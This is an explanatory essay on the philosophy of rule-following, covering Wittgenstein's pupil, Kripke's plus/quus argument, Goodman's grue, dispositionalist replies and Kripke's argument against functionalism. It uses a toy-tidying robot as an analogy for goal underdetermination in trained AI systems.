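# Rule-following, Brandom's gerrymandering objection, and the underdetermination of goals in trained AI systems

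## What separates following a rule from behaving regularly?

Any finite stretch of behaviour fits many different rules, and those rules differ on cases that have not come up yet. The central puzzle about rule-following in the philosophy of language and mind is what, if anything, makes it true that a person is following one of these rules and not another. People who train AI systems face a similar difficulty. A system may behave well throughout its training under any of several goals, and those goals produce different behaviour only when the system meets something new.

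The standard example comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher has trained a pupil to write out series of numbers. He writes the natural numbers for the order "+1" and 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on for "+2", and the teacher has checked his work up to 1000. When she asks him to continue the "+2" series, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She tells him to look at what he is doing, but he points to the series and protests that he went on in the same way, as he thought he had to.

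It is hard to know what the teacher should say next. Going over the old examples won't help, since the pupil agrees with every one of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil simply finds it natural to hear "+2" as other people would hear an order to go up in twos as far as 1000, then in fours as far as 2000, then in sixes, with the step growing again at each further thousand. He compares him to someone who, when another person points, looks back from the fingertip towards the wrist. Written as functions from each number to the next, the two rules are:

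- add-two: f(n) = n + 2 for every n
- the pupil's rule: g(n) = n + 2 if n is below 1000, n + 4 from 1000 up to 2000, n + 6 from 2000 up to 3000, and so on

f and g agree on all 500 steps from 0 to 1000 and first differ at step 501. Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, calls the pupil's rule "schmadd-two", a name this report keeps.

### Conforming to a rule, following it, and being subject to a law

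Conforming to a rule means behaving in a way that fits it, whatever the cause. Someone who copies down the house numbers along one side of a street conforms to add-two without thinking about arithmetic. The pupil conforms to add-two up to 1000, but he conforms equally well to schmadd-two and to any other rule that gives the same 500 steps.

A person follows a rule, rather than merely conforming to it, when she acts under it and in some way takes it as her standard, so that she can get it wrong. Someone who copies down the house numbers along one side of a street conforms to the rule "add two" but doesn't follow it. A tired bookkeeper who is adding two and writes 1003 after 1000 is still following the rule, even though she fails to conform to it at that step.

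A planet conforms to its orbit, but nothing it does could count as a mistake. When astronomers in the 1840s found Uranus off its computed path, they suspected that the computation had left something out, which turned out to be the pull of Neptune. A law of nature describes what happens, so a mismatch counts against the description or the figures that went into it. When a pupil told to "add 2" writes 1004 after 1000, however, the mismatch counts against the pupil's answer, and the teacher marks it wrong rather than revising the rule.

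A norm is a standard, stated or not, by which behaviour is correct or incorrect. The usual sign of a norm is that error is possible. If nothing a thing could do would count as incorrect, then calling its behaviour correct means only that the behaviour occurred.

Making errors does not show that a thing is following a rule. A clock that loses ten minutes a day is wrong by its owners' standard, but it has no standard of its own. Things such as clocks therefore fall between the planet, which cannot go wrong, and the bookkeeper, who has standards of her own. Much of what people say about machines depends on whether they are thinking of the clock or the bookkeeper.

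*Philosophical Investigations* casts doubt on the obvious guess that the bookkeeper differs from the clock in having an inner experience of being guided. Wittgenstein imagines a blindfolded child led by the hand, a dancer responding to a partner's slightest pressure, and a walker following a track across a field, and he finds no good candidate for an experience they share. He also invites the reader to draw a doodle and then copy it. Nothing special seems to happen during the copying. One feels that there must have been some further, elusive influence only afterwards, on saying to oneself "I was guided".

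As Child (2024) points out in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, anyone who thinks that speakers follow rules needs an account of how being guided by a rule differs from merely acting in accordance with it. Wittgenstein's readers are divided over this. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss believe that he looked for such an account in the early 1930s, decided that there was none, and dropped the idea that speaking a language is a matter of following rules. On their reading, a rule could guide a speaker only through some expression of it, and any expression is open to more than one interpretation. Child answers that the passage they rely on concerns rules in general (Wittgenstein's example is a signpost), and that Wittgenstein's point is that the signpost does show the walker where to go, without any added interpretation. Child seems to have the better case on the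 text, since Wittgenstein goes on to say that one can grasp a rule in a way that is not an interpretation. But this doesn't yet explain what guidance is.

Philosophers also disagree about the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000. John McDowell holds that someone who understands "add 2" has in mind something that only 1002 will accord with, and that the puzzle looks serious only to an observer who tries to work out the rule from outside the practice of counting by twos. Ginsborg objects that the pupil is still learning. He learned his numerals by copying them, at first with the teacher's hand on his, and he learned to continue the number series before anyone introduced the expression "+1". It would be odd to describe him as applying a rule when these exercises are how he is supposed to acquire it. On her view, he goes wrong in a more basic sense, because 1004 does not fit what he wrote before,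 and this kind of fit comes before any grasp of rules. Her point about the order of teaching is hard to dispute, but her notion of fit is less secure, because the pupil would be just as confident that 1004 fits.

### From Wittgenstein to Brandom

A year after Wittgenstein's book appeared, Wilfrid Sellars published "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), which asks how anyone could learn a first language by obeying its rules if understanding a rule already takes a language. Sellars answered that behaviour can have its pattern for a reason even if the speaker does not aim at the pattern. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke developed Wittgenstein's example of the pupil into a full sceptical argument, using an invented function, "quus", that matches addition on every sum a person has met so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and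 Intentionality* (2022) describes Kripke's book as the most widely discussed commentary on the subject. Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) drew on all three philosophers, and on Kant's remark that things in nature work according to laws while rational beings act according to their conception of laws. Brandom argued against both regulism, the view that all norms are explicit rules, and regularism, the view that norms are regularities of behaviour.

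The problem extends beyond arithmetic. Intentions, beliefs and desires also sort what happens into cases that accord with them and cases that don't. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone intends to see Sartre's play *No Exit* on Wednesday. Going to the theatre fulfils the intention, but staying at home to grade logic exams does not. So if an argument showed that there is no fact about which rule a person follows, it might also show that there is no fact about what she intends or wants. Goals sort outcomes in the same way, which is why the pupil's case is relevant to machines.

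### A robot that tidies

Suppose a company trains a household robot to put away toys. The robot's *policy* is the function from situations to actions that it carries out. For example, given a particular camera image and arm position, it closes the gripper. The policy is encoded in the numerical weights of a neural network, which training adjusts, so nobody writes the policy by hand.

The engineers do write a *reward function*, which scores outcomes or actions. Here it gives one point for every toy in the toy box at the end of a session. Say the robot goes through 10,000 sessions. After each batch, the training procedure changes the weights so that actions that led to more points become more likely. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the robot meets during these sessions and how often it meets each one. In this case, the playrooms are large or small and contain few toys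 or many, but the toy box is always beside the door.

*Generalization* means applying what training produced to cases that training did not include. The company sells the robot to a family whose toy box stands under the window. A robot that carries toys to the box will earn full marks there, and one that carries them to the spot beside the door will earn nothing. Over the 10,000 training sessions, the two would have earned exactly the same points. Their behavior diverges only in the family's playroom, just as schmadd-two diverges from adding two only at 1000. Researchers speak of goal misgeneralization when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The same vocabulary applies to a language model, whose policy takes the text so far as the situation and the next piece of text as the action.

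The heap is a mistake by the company's standard, just as a slow clock is wrong by its owner's. The reward function counts toys in the box, so it would have given the heap zero. The training procedure used that function to adjust the robot's weights, but it does not follow that the robot now treats the function as a standard to meet. Whether the robot has also made a mistake by a standard of its own, as the bookkeeper who writes 1003 has, is a separate question.

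The policy gives an action for every input that the robot could receive, so there is a definite fact about what the robot would do in the family's playroom even if the family never switches it on. (If the policy involves chance, the fact is about probabilities.) But what it would be correct for the robot to do there is a separate question, which the policy doesn't settle, at least not directly.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

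*Underdetermination* occurs when the evidence does not settle which of several hypotheses is true, though one of them may be. For example, a muddy footprint that fits the boots of two suspects leaves open which of them crossed the garden. One of them may well have done so, and a witness or a second print could show which. *Indeterminacy* occurs when no fact at all settles which of several descriptions is true. Whether Hamlet's blood group was A or B is indeterminate, because Shakespeare wrote nothing that bears on it and there is no Hamlet beyond what Shakespeare wrote, so there is no further evidence to find.

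Until the pupil passes 1000, the teacher can't tell whether he has learned add-two or schmadd-two. This looks like ordinary underdetermination. The numbers he writes next are strong evidence against add-two, but they fit any number of rules that agree up to 1012 and then diverge.

The sceptical reading of Wittgenstein, as Ginsborg lays it out, also questions whether the teacher knows which rule she herself had in mind. Wittgenstein asks whether, when she gave the order, she also meant that the pupil should write 1868 after 1866, and 100036 after 100034. She didn't think of those steps at the time. She will say that she meant him to write the next but one number after every number he wrote, and that all the particular steps follow from this. But she and the pupil disagree about what follows from that sentence at a particular step. If she can find nothing in her own mind that singles out 1002,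 the problem can't be that other people's minds are hidden from her.

Kripke's sceptic turns this into an explicit claim of indeterminacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the sceptic grants that a person remembers her past use perfectly and can access every fact about her mind and behaviour that might bear on what she meant. If she still cannot produce a fact that singles out addition, the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists. Paul Boghossian and others therefore take the argument to be about what facts there are, not what anyone can know. Ginsborg disputes this and defends a reading on which the argument does concern knowledge.

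Evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well is not, by itself, a reason to think that neither is true. To get from underdetermination to indeterminacy, one must also show that the evidence includes every fact that could have decided between the hypotheses. This is why Kripke's sceptic has to go through the candidate facts one at a time.

Engineers can collect far more evidence about the robot than any teacher has about a pupil. They can copy the policy, run it in ten thousand playrooms with the box in a different place each time, and record every weight in the network. They would learn a great deal about what the robot does, but they might still not know what its goal is, because two goals that differ in some situations may still require the same actions in all ten thousand rooms.

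When a trained system's behavior fits several goals, does it have one of them that its makers haven't yet identified, or is there no fact about which goal it has? How far do philosophers' arguments about how people follow rules apply to such a system?

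## Why can no record of past answers show which rule was followed?

Kripke's argument begins with a sum that someone has never done before. Suppose a woman has done plenty of addition, but never with a number above 56. She works out 68 + 57, checks it and answers 125. A sceptic then tells her that she should have said 5.

He has no quarrel with her arithmetic, and he agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. But her answer also has to be right in what Kripke calls the metalinguistic sense: it has to be the answer that "+" requires, given what she has meant by "+" up to now. Perhaps, he suggests, she has always meant quus by it. Kripke writes quus as ⊕ and defines it in two lines:

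- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise

There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, and plus and quus give the same answer for every pair. Even if she had worked through them all, her answers would match those of someone who meant quus. In the sceptic's story, she did mean quus and has only today become confused about her earlier usage.

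Kripke doesn't expect anyone to believe this, and he calls the hypothesis wild. It involves no contradiction, though, so if it is false, some fact about the woman must make it false. The sceptic asks her to name that fact. Besides the perfect memory and full access to her own mind and behaviour that he allows her, he grants, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, that her senses work and that she can add. He even leaves alone what she means by "plus" today, since he needs words with settled meanings to put his question at all. The argument then runs as follows:

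1. If she meant plus and not quus, some fact about her made it so.
2. She has access to every fact about her mind and behaviour that could have made it so.
3. So if there were such a fact, she could cite it.
4. Nothing she can cite singles out plus.
5. So there was no such fact, and she did not mean plus.
6. The sceptic can repeat all this tomorrow about what she means today, and he can repeat it for any other speaker and any other word.

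Kripke writes that, on this argument, "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air", a conclusion he finds intolerable. He presents the argument as one that struck him when he read Wittgenstein, and does not endorse it. The solution he finds in Wittgenstein depends on a speaker's agreement with her community. The sceptic spends most of the argument on step 4.

### Three points and any fourth

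Step 4 rests on a simple mathematical fact. For any finite list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) in which no input occurs twice, any new input x*, and any output y*, there is a function f that gives yᵢ for each xᵢ and y* for x*. One such function gives the listed outputs for the listed inputs, y* for x*, and 0 for every other input.

That may look like cheating, because a function patched together from separate cases hardly seems to be a rule. But single formulas do the job too. Suppose the record consists of the three points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). Here are two formulas that fit it:

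- f(x) = 2x
- g(x) = 2x − ½(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

When x is 1, 2 or 3, one of the brackets in g equals zero, so the extra term vanishes and g agrees with f. When x is 4, the brackets multiply to 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so f(4) = 8 but g(4) = 8 − 3 = 5. Replacing −½ with (y* − 8)/6 gives a formula that equals y* at 4, for any choice of y*. A fourth observation of (4, 8) would rule out g, but one could then add a bracket (x − 4) and repeat the construction at x = 5.

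Varzi (2008), in *Patterns, Rules, and Inferences*, traces the idea back to Leibniz, who held that if someone scatters ink spots on paper at random, some curve with a definite formula will pass through them all. Lagrange later found a general method for constructing such formulas. In another of Varzi's examples, someone writes 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and asks a friend to guess the rule. The friend says "odd numbers", but the first person continues 33, 55, 77, 99, 111, because he was writing each odd digit once, then each one twice, then each one three times. Even this longer list fits another rule, which is to list in increasing order the numbers that contain only odd digits and read the same in both directions. The next number would be 333 under the first person's rule and 131 under this one.

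Insisting that the sequence isn't random may not help. Varzi considers a strict definition, on which a sequence is random if no description of it is more efficient than writing it out. No general procedure can decide whether a given sequence is random in this sense, so the friend may know that the sequence has a rule and still be unable to tell which continuations to eliminate.

These results depend on allowing any function as a candidate. If the friend knew that the rule had the form ax + b, two points would determine a and b. People who guess rules successfully are usually in a similar position, because they disregard far-fetched rules from the start. But the woman can't answer the sceptic by saying that her rule was of the ordinary kind, because that is itself a claim about which rule she followed, and he will ask what made it true.

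### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar puzzle about evidence. A thing is *grue* if it is green before some chosen time t and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before t has looked green, as one would expect whether all emeralds are green or all are grue. Goodman wanted to know why everybody still takes these observations to support the prediction that emeralds will stay green after t.

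Goodman's puzzle is about which predictions the evidence supports, and it takes for granted what "green" and "grue" mean. There is also a fact about what colour emeralds will be after t, which anyone can learn by waiting. Kripke's sceptic asks what a speaker has meant by "green", given that everything she has said so far also fits grue. Waiting won't settle this, because if she still calls only green things "green" after t, the sceptic can say that she has lost track of her own meaning, just as he said about 125.

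Kripke himself compares Wittgenstein's problem with Goodman's. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* describes this as strange, since Kripke also calls Wittgenstein's problem the most original sceptical problem philosophy has seen. The two puzzles differ more than they appear to, because someone who solved Goodman's would know which predictions to trust but might still not know what makes it true that a person's word means green.

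### What an answer has to do

Kripke sets two conditions on any fact the woman might cite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them the extensionality condition and the normativity condition.

The extensionality condition, which hardly anyone disputes, is that the fact must pick out the right function. It has to make 125 the correct answer to "68 + 57" and settle the correct answer for every other pair of numbers, including numbers too large for anyone to write down. The same condition applies to words outside arithmetic. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, points out that if someone means horse by "horse", the word applies correctly to horses on Alpha Centauri and in Imperial Armenia, but not to cows in either place.

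The normativity condition is that the fact must show why she *ought* to answer 125. Suppose a neurologist discovered the chain of nerve impulses that led her to say "125". That would explain why she said it. But if she had said "5", another chain would have explained that equally well, and neither explanation shows which answer was right. Kripke wants something she could offer in defence of her answer, so that it isn't an arbitrary leap.

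Philosophers disagree about how much this "ought" involves. Boghossian originally took it to mean only that words have conditions of correct use. If "green" means green, it is correct to apply it to green things and incorrect to apply it to others. *Meaning is Normative* (2012), a reply to Anandi Hattiangadi, reports that she thinks talk of the normativity of meaning conflates two claims. She accepts what she calls Correctness, which is roughly Boghossian's claim, but rejects what she calls Prescriptivity, the claim that meaning also prescribes how people are to use their words. Glüer and Wikforss also deny that meaning is normative in this stronger sense.

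A shopkeeper who tells a customer that 68 + 57 is 135 in order to overcharge him says something false, partly because "+" means plus. She has also done wrong, but the wrong seems to be dishonesty. She would not have been telling that lie if she had meant something else by "+", so the meaning of the sign hardly forbids it. Daniel Whiting, however, argues that meaning does create an obligation not to apply words incorrectly and a permission to apply them correctly, though other considerations can override either one. He can say that the shopkeeper breaks this obligation as well as the obligation to be honest. It is hard to prove him wrong, but it is also hard to see what the obligation about words adds to the one about honesty.

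The sceptic doesn't need to win this dispute. Ginsborg (2020), in *Going on as one ought*, observes that in Kripke's best-known statement of the condition, the speaker should answer 125 *if* she intends to accord with what she meant in the past. Boghossian leaves out the "if" clause when he quotes the sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke told a seminar in 2021 that he had only ever had a conditional "ought" in mind. A conditional "ought" is enough to make trouble for the woman, because she does intend to accord with what she meant and can't say what would accord with it.

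### The facts she might cite

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts at least ten kinds of fact that the sceptic considers. A person's dispositions to give certain answers, and the workings of machines that add, raise separate problems. Kripke also rejects the suggestion that plus is the simpler hypothesis, and he quickly rejects most of the others.

Her obvious reply is that she learned addition as a procedure, not as a list of answers. To add x and y, she counts out a heap of x marbles and a heap of y marbles, pushes them together, and counts the result. With 68 and 57 marbles this gives 125. The sceptic asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, at least one of which held 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. All her past counting fits quounting too. If she explains "count"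 with a further instruction, he will reinterpret that instruction as well.

Appealing to general laws of arithmetic fails for the same reason. She might say she always accepted that x + 0 = x for every number x. This law is true of plus and false of quus, since 60 ⊕ 0 = 5. But if by "every number" she meant every number below 57, the law holds for quus as well.

A picture in her mind wouldn't show which rule she follows, because a picture doesn't determine how it should be applied. She may see two heaps of marbles merging into one whenever she adds, but someone who meant quus could have the same picture and apply it differently when the heaps got large. Even a mental sample for a word like "green" has this problem, since an imagined green patch is as good a sample of grue (before t) as it is of green.

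Kripke argues that even if meaning plus has a special feel, which she knows by introspection, that feeling has no bearing on the answer. If she got a particular kind of headache whenever she thought about "+", the headache would not help her decide between 125 and 5. This seems right, and Wittgenstein likewise found no experience common to all cases of being guided.

Another reply draws on the mathematician and philosopher Gottlob Frege, who held that words express *senses*, abstract objects that exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. The sense of "+" would settle the answer for every one of the infinitely many pairs of numbers. But the woman still has to grasp this sense and not the sense of "quus". Some fact about her must make it the one she grasps, and the sceptic can interpret any fact she points to as showing that she grasps the sense of "quus" instead.

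### Meaning as a primitive state

She could still refuse to say what meaning plus *consists in*, a reply many philosophers have found attractive. On this view, meaning plus is a state in its own right that cannot be reduced to her behaviour, images or feelings.

Kripke concedes that this may be irrefutable, but he calls it desperate. The state would have to exist in a finite mind and yet settle the correct answer for infinitely many pairs of numbers that she has never thought of. She would also have to know that she was in it without working this out from anything else. He finds it mysterious how such a state could exist.

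Calling something mysterious doesn't refute it, and Boghossian ends up defending a view of this kind. Crispin Wright goes further and argues that the sceptic unfairly restricts which facts can be cited. Miller (2024) quotes his example in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*. Someone says, "Yesterday, I saw it raining." A sceptic lets her cite any fact, so long as she doesn't assume that she knows anything about what she saw. She can't say that she remembers seeing the rain. She can cite the damp ground, the weather report in the newspaper, and what she now *seems* to remember, but all of that is compatible with her having seen nothing. So, by the reasoning of Kripke's sceptic, there is no fact about what she saw. The same reasoning will apply tomorrow to whatever anyone sees today, so it implies that nobody ever sees anything.

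Something has clearly gone wrong there, which is a good reason to distrust step 4. The woman fails to cite a suitable fact partly because the sceptic won't accept "I meant plus" as one. But Wright does not think this settles the matter. He compares meaning with courage. If a soldier runs away at the first sight of the enemy, and nothing else explains it, he was not brave, even if he sincerely believed he was. Similarly, if the woman starts confidently answering 5 whenever the numbers get large, people will conclude that she did not mean plus. But people ordinarily know what they mean without waiting to see how they behave, whereas nobody can expect to be believed just for saying he is brave. Anyone who takes meaning to be primitive still has to explain how one state can be both answerable to later conduct and known in advance.

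### Is the problem about knowledge?

Most commentators, including Wright, Colin McGinn and Warren Goldfarb, agree with Boghossian that the sceptic is asking what *makes it true* that the woman meant plus, although much of what he says is about what she can know or justify. Miller defends this reading against Ginsborg.

The sceptic in Descartes's *Meditations* asks how Descartes can know that he is sitting by the fire and not dreaming. This sceptic relies on the limits of Descartes's evidence and doesn't conclude that there is no fact about where Descartes is sitting. Kripke's sceptic has lifted those limits, so the problem he raises can't be a shortage of evidence. Kripke says that even an omniscient God would find nothing to distinguish plus from quus, and he calls the reference to God "merely a dramatic device". On Miller's reading, steps 2 and 3 are dramatic devices too, and one could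 drop them and argue directly that no fact about her mental life, behaviour or social history constitutes her meaning plus.

Ginsborg thinks that the argument needs a step about knowledge. As she reconstructs it, the woman doesn't know that she meant plus, so she doesn't know that 125 accords with her earlier uses of "+". But to mean something by an expression, a person has to know how to use it in accord with earlier uses. Therefore the woman means nothing by "+". The conclusion is still that there is no meaning, but the reason is now that she doesn't know how to go on. In *Putting Wittgenstein Back into Kripkenstein* (2024), Ginsborg puts the worry in Wittgenstein's terms, saying that the speaker goes on "blindly", without the understanding that meaningful use requires.

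She has two main complaints about the usual reading. One is that it makes the sceptic too easy to answer, since one can reply that someone's meaning plus is a primitive fact. Miller answers that this reply still leaves much to explain, as Wright's comparison with courage shows. He adds that her own version can be answered just as quickly with "I just know what I meant."

The other complaint is that step 3 doesn't follow. Even if the woman couldn't justify her belief with all the evidence, there might still have been something for her to be right about. Miller replies that the step doesn't require every truth to be knowable, only that truths about what people mean aren't forever beyond all possible evidence. This assumption is substantive but modest, since it would be very odd if she had meant plus all her life and a complete record of her mind, her conduct and her society gave nobody any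 reason to think so.

Miller has the stronger case on Kripke's text. Ginsborg suggests that when Kripke denies that the challenge is epistemological, he is describing only its conclusion. But Kripke makes his remark about what God would know before he concludes that there was no fact, and he offers it as a reason for that conclusion.

Ginsborg also thinks she can answer her version of the argument, whether or not it is the better one. On her account, the woman can know that 125 fits her earlier answers without knowing what she meant by "+". Ginsborg finds the same basic kind of fit in the case of Wittgenstein's pupil. The woman could even admit that she used to mean quus and still insist that 125 is the right way to go on from her earlier answers.

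Miller raises three difficulties for Ginsborg. First, few people can remember more than a fraction of the sums they have done, so it is unclear how anyone could know what fits those sums. Second, no two people have done the same sums, yet everyone ought to say 125. This seems less serious, because different beginnings can call for the same next step. Third, real histories contain mistakes. Miller imagines a child who has written 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16 and so on up to 40. Ginsborg presumably wants 42 to fit. To get that result, she has to discount the 15 as a slip, and it is hard to see what makes it a slip except that the child was meant to be adding two.

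## Can dispositions, design or a history of selection settle the rule?

The woman has never added a number above 56, but before anyone asked her for 68 + 57, it was already true that she would say 125. On the dispositional view, to mean plus by "+" is to be disposed to give the sum when asked for "x + y", and to mean quus is to be disposed to give 5 whenever either number is 57 or more.

A disposition is what a thing would do in given circumstances, including circumstances that never arise. A wine glass is fragile even if it is never dropped. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, shows the appeal of using dispositions to settle the rule with an invented word, "karatakai", which some people use for the colour of a certain fruit when it is ripe. One day they meet a new shade. Their past use of the word can't tell them whether it applies, but they presumably already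 had dispositions about that shade, and these could settle the matter.

The dispositional view is supposed to explain what meaning is, so it has to describe the dispositions without mentioning what anyone means or intends, which is hard to do.

### Sums too long to finish

Some numbers are so long that the woman would die before she had read them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. Kripke therefore redefines quus so that it agrees with plus when the numbers are small enough for her to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 otherwise. Nothing she would ever say distinguishes plus from this function. Philosophers call this the finitude problem.

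Kripke argues that nobody knows what a person would say if she had a longer life and a larger brain. She might go mad, or start to answer in a quus-like way. We could stipulate that she would still carry out her intentions for "+", but then she would give the sum only if she had intended plus, which is the fact the sceptic asked for.

Simon Blackburn thinks Kripke's idea of dispositions is too narrow. A fragile glass could break in infinitely many places and ways. It would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although no ordinary glass would last long enough to get there. In the same way, Blackburn suggests, the woman has an extended disposition that covers the enormous sums. The answer she would accept is the one she would reach by repeating, often enough, the procedures she is disposed to use.

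The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that using a procedure is already following a rule, so Blackburn can't rely on that phrase. It also gives Boghossian's reply to the comparison, which is that a glass on Alpha Centauri would be the same sort of object as it is on Earth. But the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to answer the enormous sums, and she would then no longer be a finite animal. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but no one would conclude that she has the potential to become world champion.

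Jared Warren's version, which Guardo sets out, doesn't need the giant brain. To add two long numbers on paper, the woman works one column at a time. Each column contains two digits and perhaps a carried 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, and she can manage all of them. Warren says she has a *composite* disposition to give the sum of two enormous numbers if her dispositions for the separate steps, linked together, would produce that sum, even though she would die long before reaching the last column.

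This is the most promising of the replies, but it relies on her getting every column right. Suppose she slips only once in 10,000 columns. Over a million columns, the linked steps would contain about a hundred slips, and the final number would almost certainly not be the sum. Warren would have to exclude the slips, and to do that he needs to say what makes them slips. He admits that solving the finitude problem depends on solving the problem of error.

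A dispositionalist could also require less of the speaker. Båve's *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions* (2020) argues that meaning something can require much less than giving the sum of any pair of numbers, and that the requirement can concern how a person responds when considering certain inferences. That would avoid the long sums, but an inference about all numbers helps only if "all numbers" has its usual meaning, and the sceptic has already offered to reinterpret that phrase.

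### Smith forgets to carry

Smith has a disposition to forget to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, he adds 9 and 9, writes down the 8, forgets the 1, adds the other two digits and answers 28. He will say that 27 + 35 is 52. When there is nothing to carry, as in 12 + 13, he gets the sum right.

The natural description is that Smith means plus and keeps making the same mistake. But if his dispositions determine what he means, then he means a different function, addition without carrying, and 28 is the correct value of that function for 19 and 19. On this view, anyone who makes a mistake regularly enough is computing a different function correctly.

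A disposition to correct himself when he checks his work would not settle which rule Smith is following, because people are also disposed to *mis*correct themselves. Ruth Millikan, whose own answer to Kripke appeals to natural selection, makes this point in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) and says that she often miscorrects herself with long columns of figures. People would surely also accept a wrong correction from somebody else in some circumstances.

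Warren responds by counting only some of a person's dispositions. *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (Berg 2025) sets out Warren's three conditions. A situation is *normal* if nothing inside or outside the person interferes with her general cognitive functioning. A disposition is *general* if she acts on it in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind. It is *stable* if the proportion of other answers approaches zero as she makes more and more attempts. She means plus if her disposition to give sums is general and stable over normal situations.

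These conditions work well for someone who adds badly when drunk or exhausted, but they are less helpful with Smith, who may be sober, well rested and entirely consistent. Berg describes a similar case, in which a man calls both elms and beeches "elms". He knows that they are different trees and that the word names only one of them, but he can't tell which is which. Warren's account implies that "elm", as this man uses it, means *elm or beech*. Berg rightly calls this odd, because the man would say that he must be misnaming some of the trees.

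Critics also charge Warren with circularity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his normal situations must exclude cases where the woman means some quus-like function and gives the sum by mistake. There are infinitely many such functions, and it is hard to see how to exclude them all except by stipulating that she means plus. Put like this, the charge seems a little unfair, because Warren claims that a suitable disposition to give sums *makes it true* that she means plus. He would therefore deny that the excluded cases are possible.

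Berg has a better objection. Warren concedes that people may still make errors in normal situations, because some "rogue interfering factors may have slipped through the net". But if a person's dispositions in normal situations set the standard, it is unclear what standard these errors violate. Even if such errors are rare, Warren still has to explain what makes them errors.

Berg also shows that the stability condition excludes very little. If the woman's attempts at 68 + 57 are numbered, she might mean by "+" a function that requires 5 on every prime-numbered attempt and 125 on the others. If she always says 125, she is wrong by that function on 168 of the first thousand attempts and on 78,498 of the first million, which is less than 8 per cent. The proportion keeps falling towards zero, so her answers count as stable for this function as well as for plus. Warren could reply that plus fits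 her answers better because it has no exceptions. But real people make mistakes, and once she has made some, a function that counts them as correct will fit her answers better than plus does.

Henry Jackman thinks that Kripke's objections assume an atomistic version of dispositionalism, on which a word's meaning depends only on the speaker's disposition to use that word. On a holistic version, it depends on all of the speaker's dispositions together. This seems to help with Smith. Perhaps he would count 38 chairs in two rows of nineteen, notice that this doesn't match his answer of 28, and be bothered. People do rely on this kind of evidence when they decide that someone has made a mistake.

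Smith might, however, trust his 28 and conclude that he has miscounted the chairs. A holist considers both dispositions but still has to explain why one should override the other. Guardo asks more generally what entitles a dispositionalist to privilege some dispositions as the ones that determine meaning. It would be circular to answer that they are the dispositions on which people get things right.

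### What she would say and what she should say

Kripke's remaining objection is that a disposition concerns what the woman *would* answer, whereas meaning plus bears on what she *should* answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks almost all the other objections come down to this one.

He illustrates it with the meaningless sign "*". When the woman is shown "4 * 9", she writes whatever number comes into her head. If determinism is true, there is a definite number she would write for every pair of numbers, just as there is with "+", but no answer to "4 * 9" could be wrong.

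Warren might say that her answers to "4 * 9" would vary from day to day, so she has no stable disposition. But suppose that 4 and 9 always make her think of 22, the way a certain tune might always remind her of a certain street. Her disposition is now stable, but 22 is still neither right nor wrong. Brandom makes the related point that nobody violates their own dispositions. This objection requires only that some answers be incorrect, not that meaning impose duties.

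### What counts as a breakdown

We can say that a pocket calculator has given the wrong answer, even though it has no mind for the sceptic to ask about. So perhaps the woman could build an adding machine and use it to settle what she meant.

A mechanical adder whose carrying lever has stuck gives 28 for 19 + 19, just as Smith does, and its owner sends it for repair. A physically identical machine could belong to a cipher clerk. Some pencil-and-paper ciphers require adding digits without carrying, so the clerk's machine works correctly when it gives 28. Nothing inside the two machines makes one broken and the other sound.

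Kripke argued along these lines in his 1982 book and went further in a 1984 lecture in Austria, where he spoke for himself rather than for Wittgenstein. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the lecture's argument from a transcript. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the view that mental states resemble the states of a computer program, which can run on very different kinds of hardware. If that view is right, multiplying in one's head is running a certain sort of program, and it must be possible to say which sort.

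A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't give the product for every pair of numbers, so we can't simply define a multiplication program as one that does. An abstract program can assume unlimited memory, but any physical machine that runs it will sometimes malfunction and eventually break down for good. Burgess defines *nultiplication* as the function that gives the product when the inputs are below N, and 0 otherwise, where N is some enormous power of ten. If N is so large that nobody will ever give a machine an input that big, no output that anyone sees will distinguish multiplication from nultiplication.

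Whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on which program it is supposed to implement, not on its physical properties alone. The claim that the machine would give the product of any two numbers if it never malfunctioned therefore assumes a program. Given the program, one can check the machine against it, but the physical facts don't determine which program to use. Jeff Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) treats this as a corollary of Kripke's case against dispositions, and his *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (2018) applies it to ordinary computers. A single step in a machine's operation may be a normal step in computing one function and a breakdown in computing another.

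In *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), Edward Stabler argues that the usual view of physical computation survives Kripke's objection, and that a small addition is enough to keep it from being circular. Any account of this kind has to identify the machine's normal operation without mentioning the function the machine is supposed to compute. That seems difficult, because the normal operation of one of the two adders is a fault in the other.

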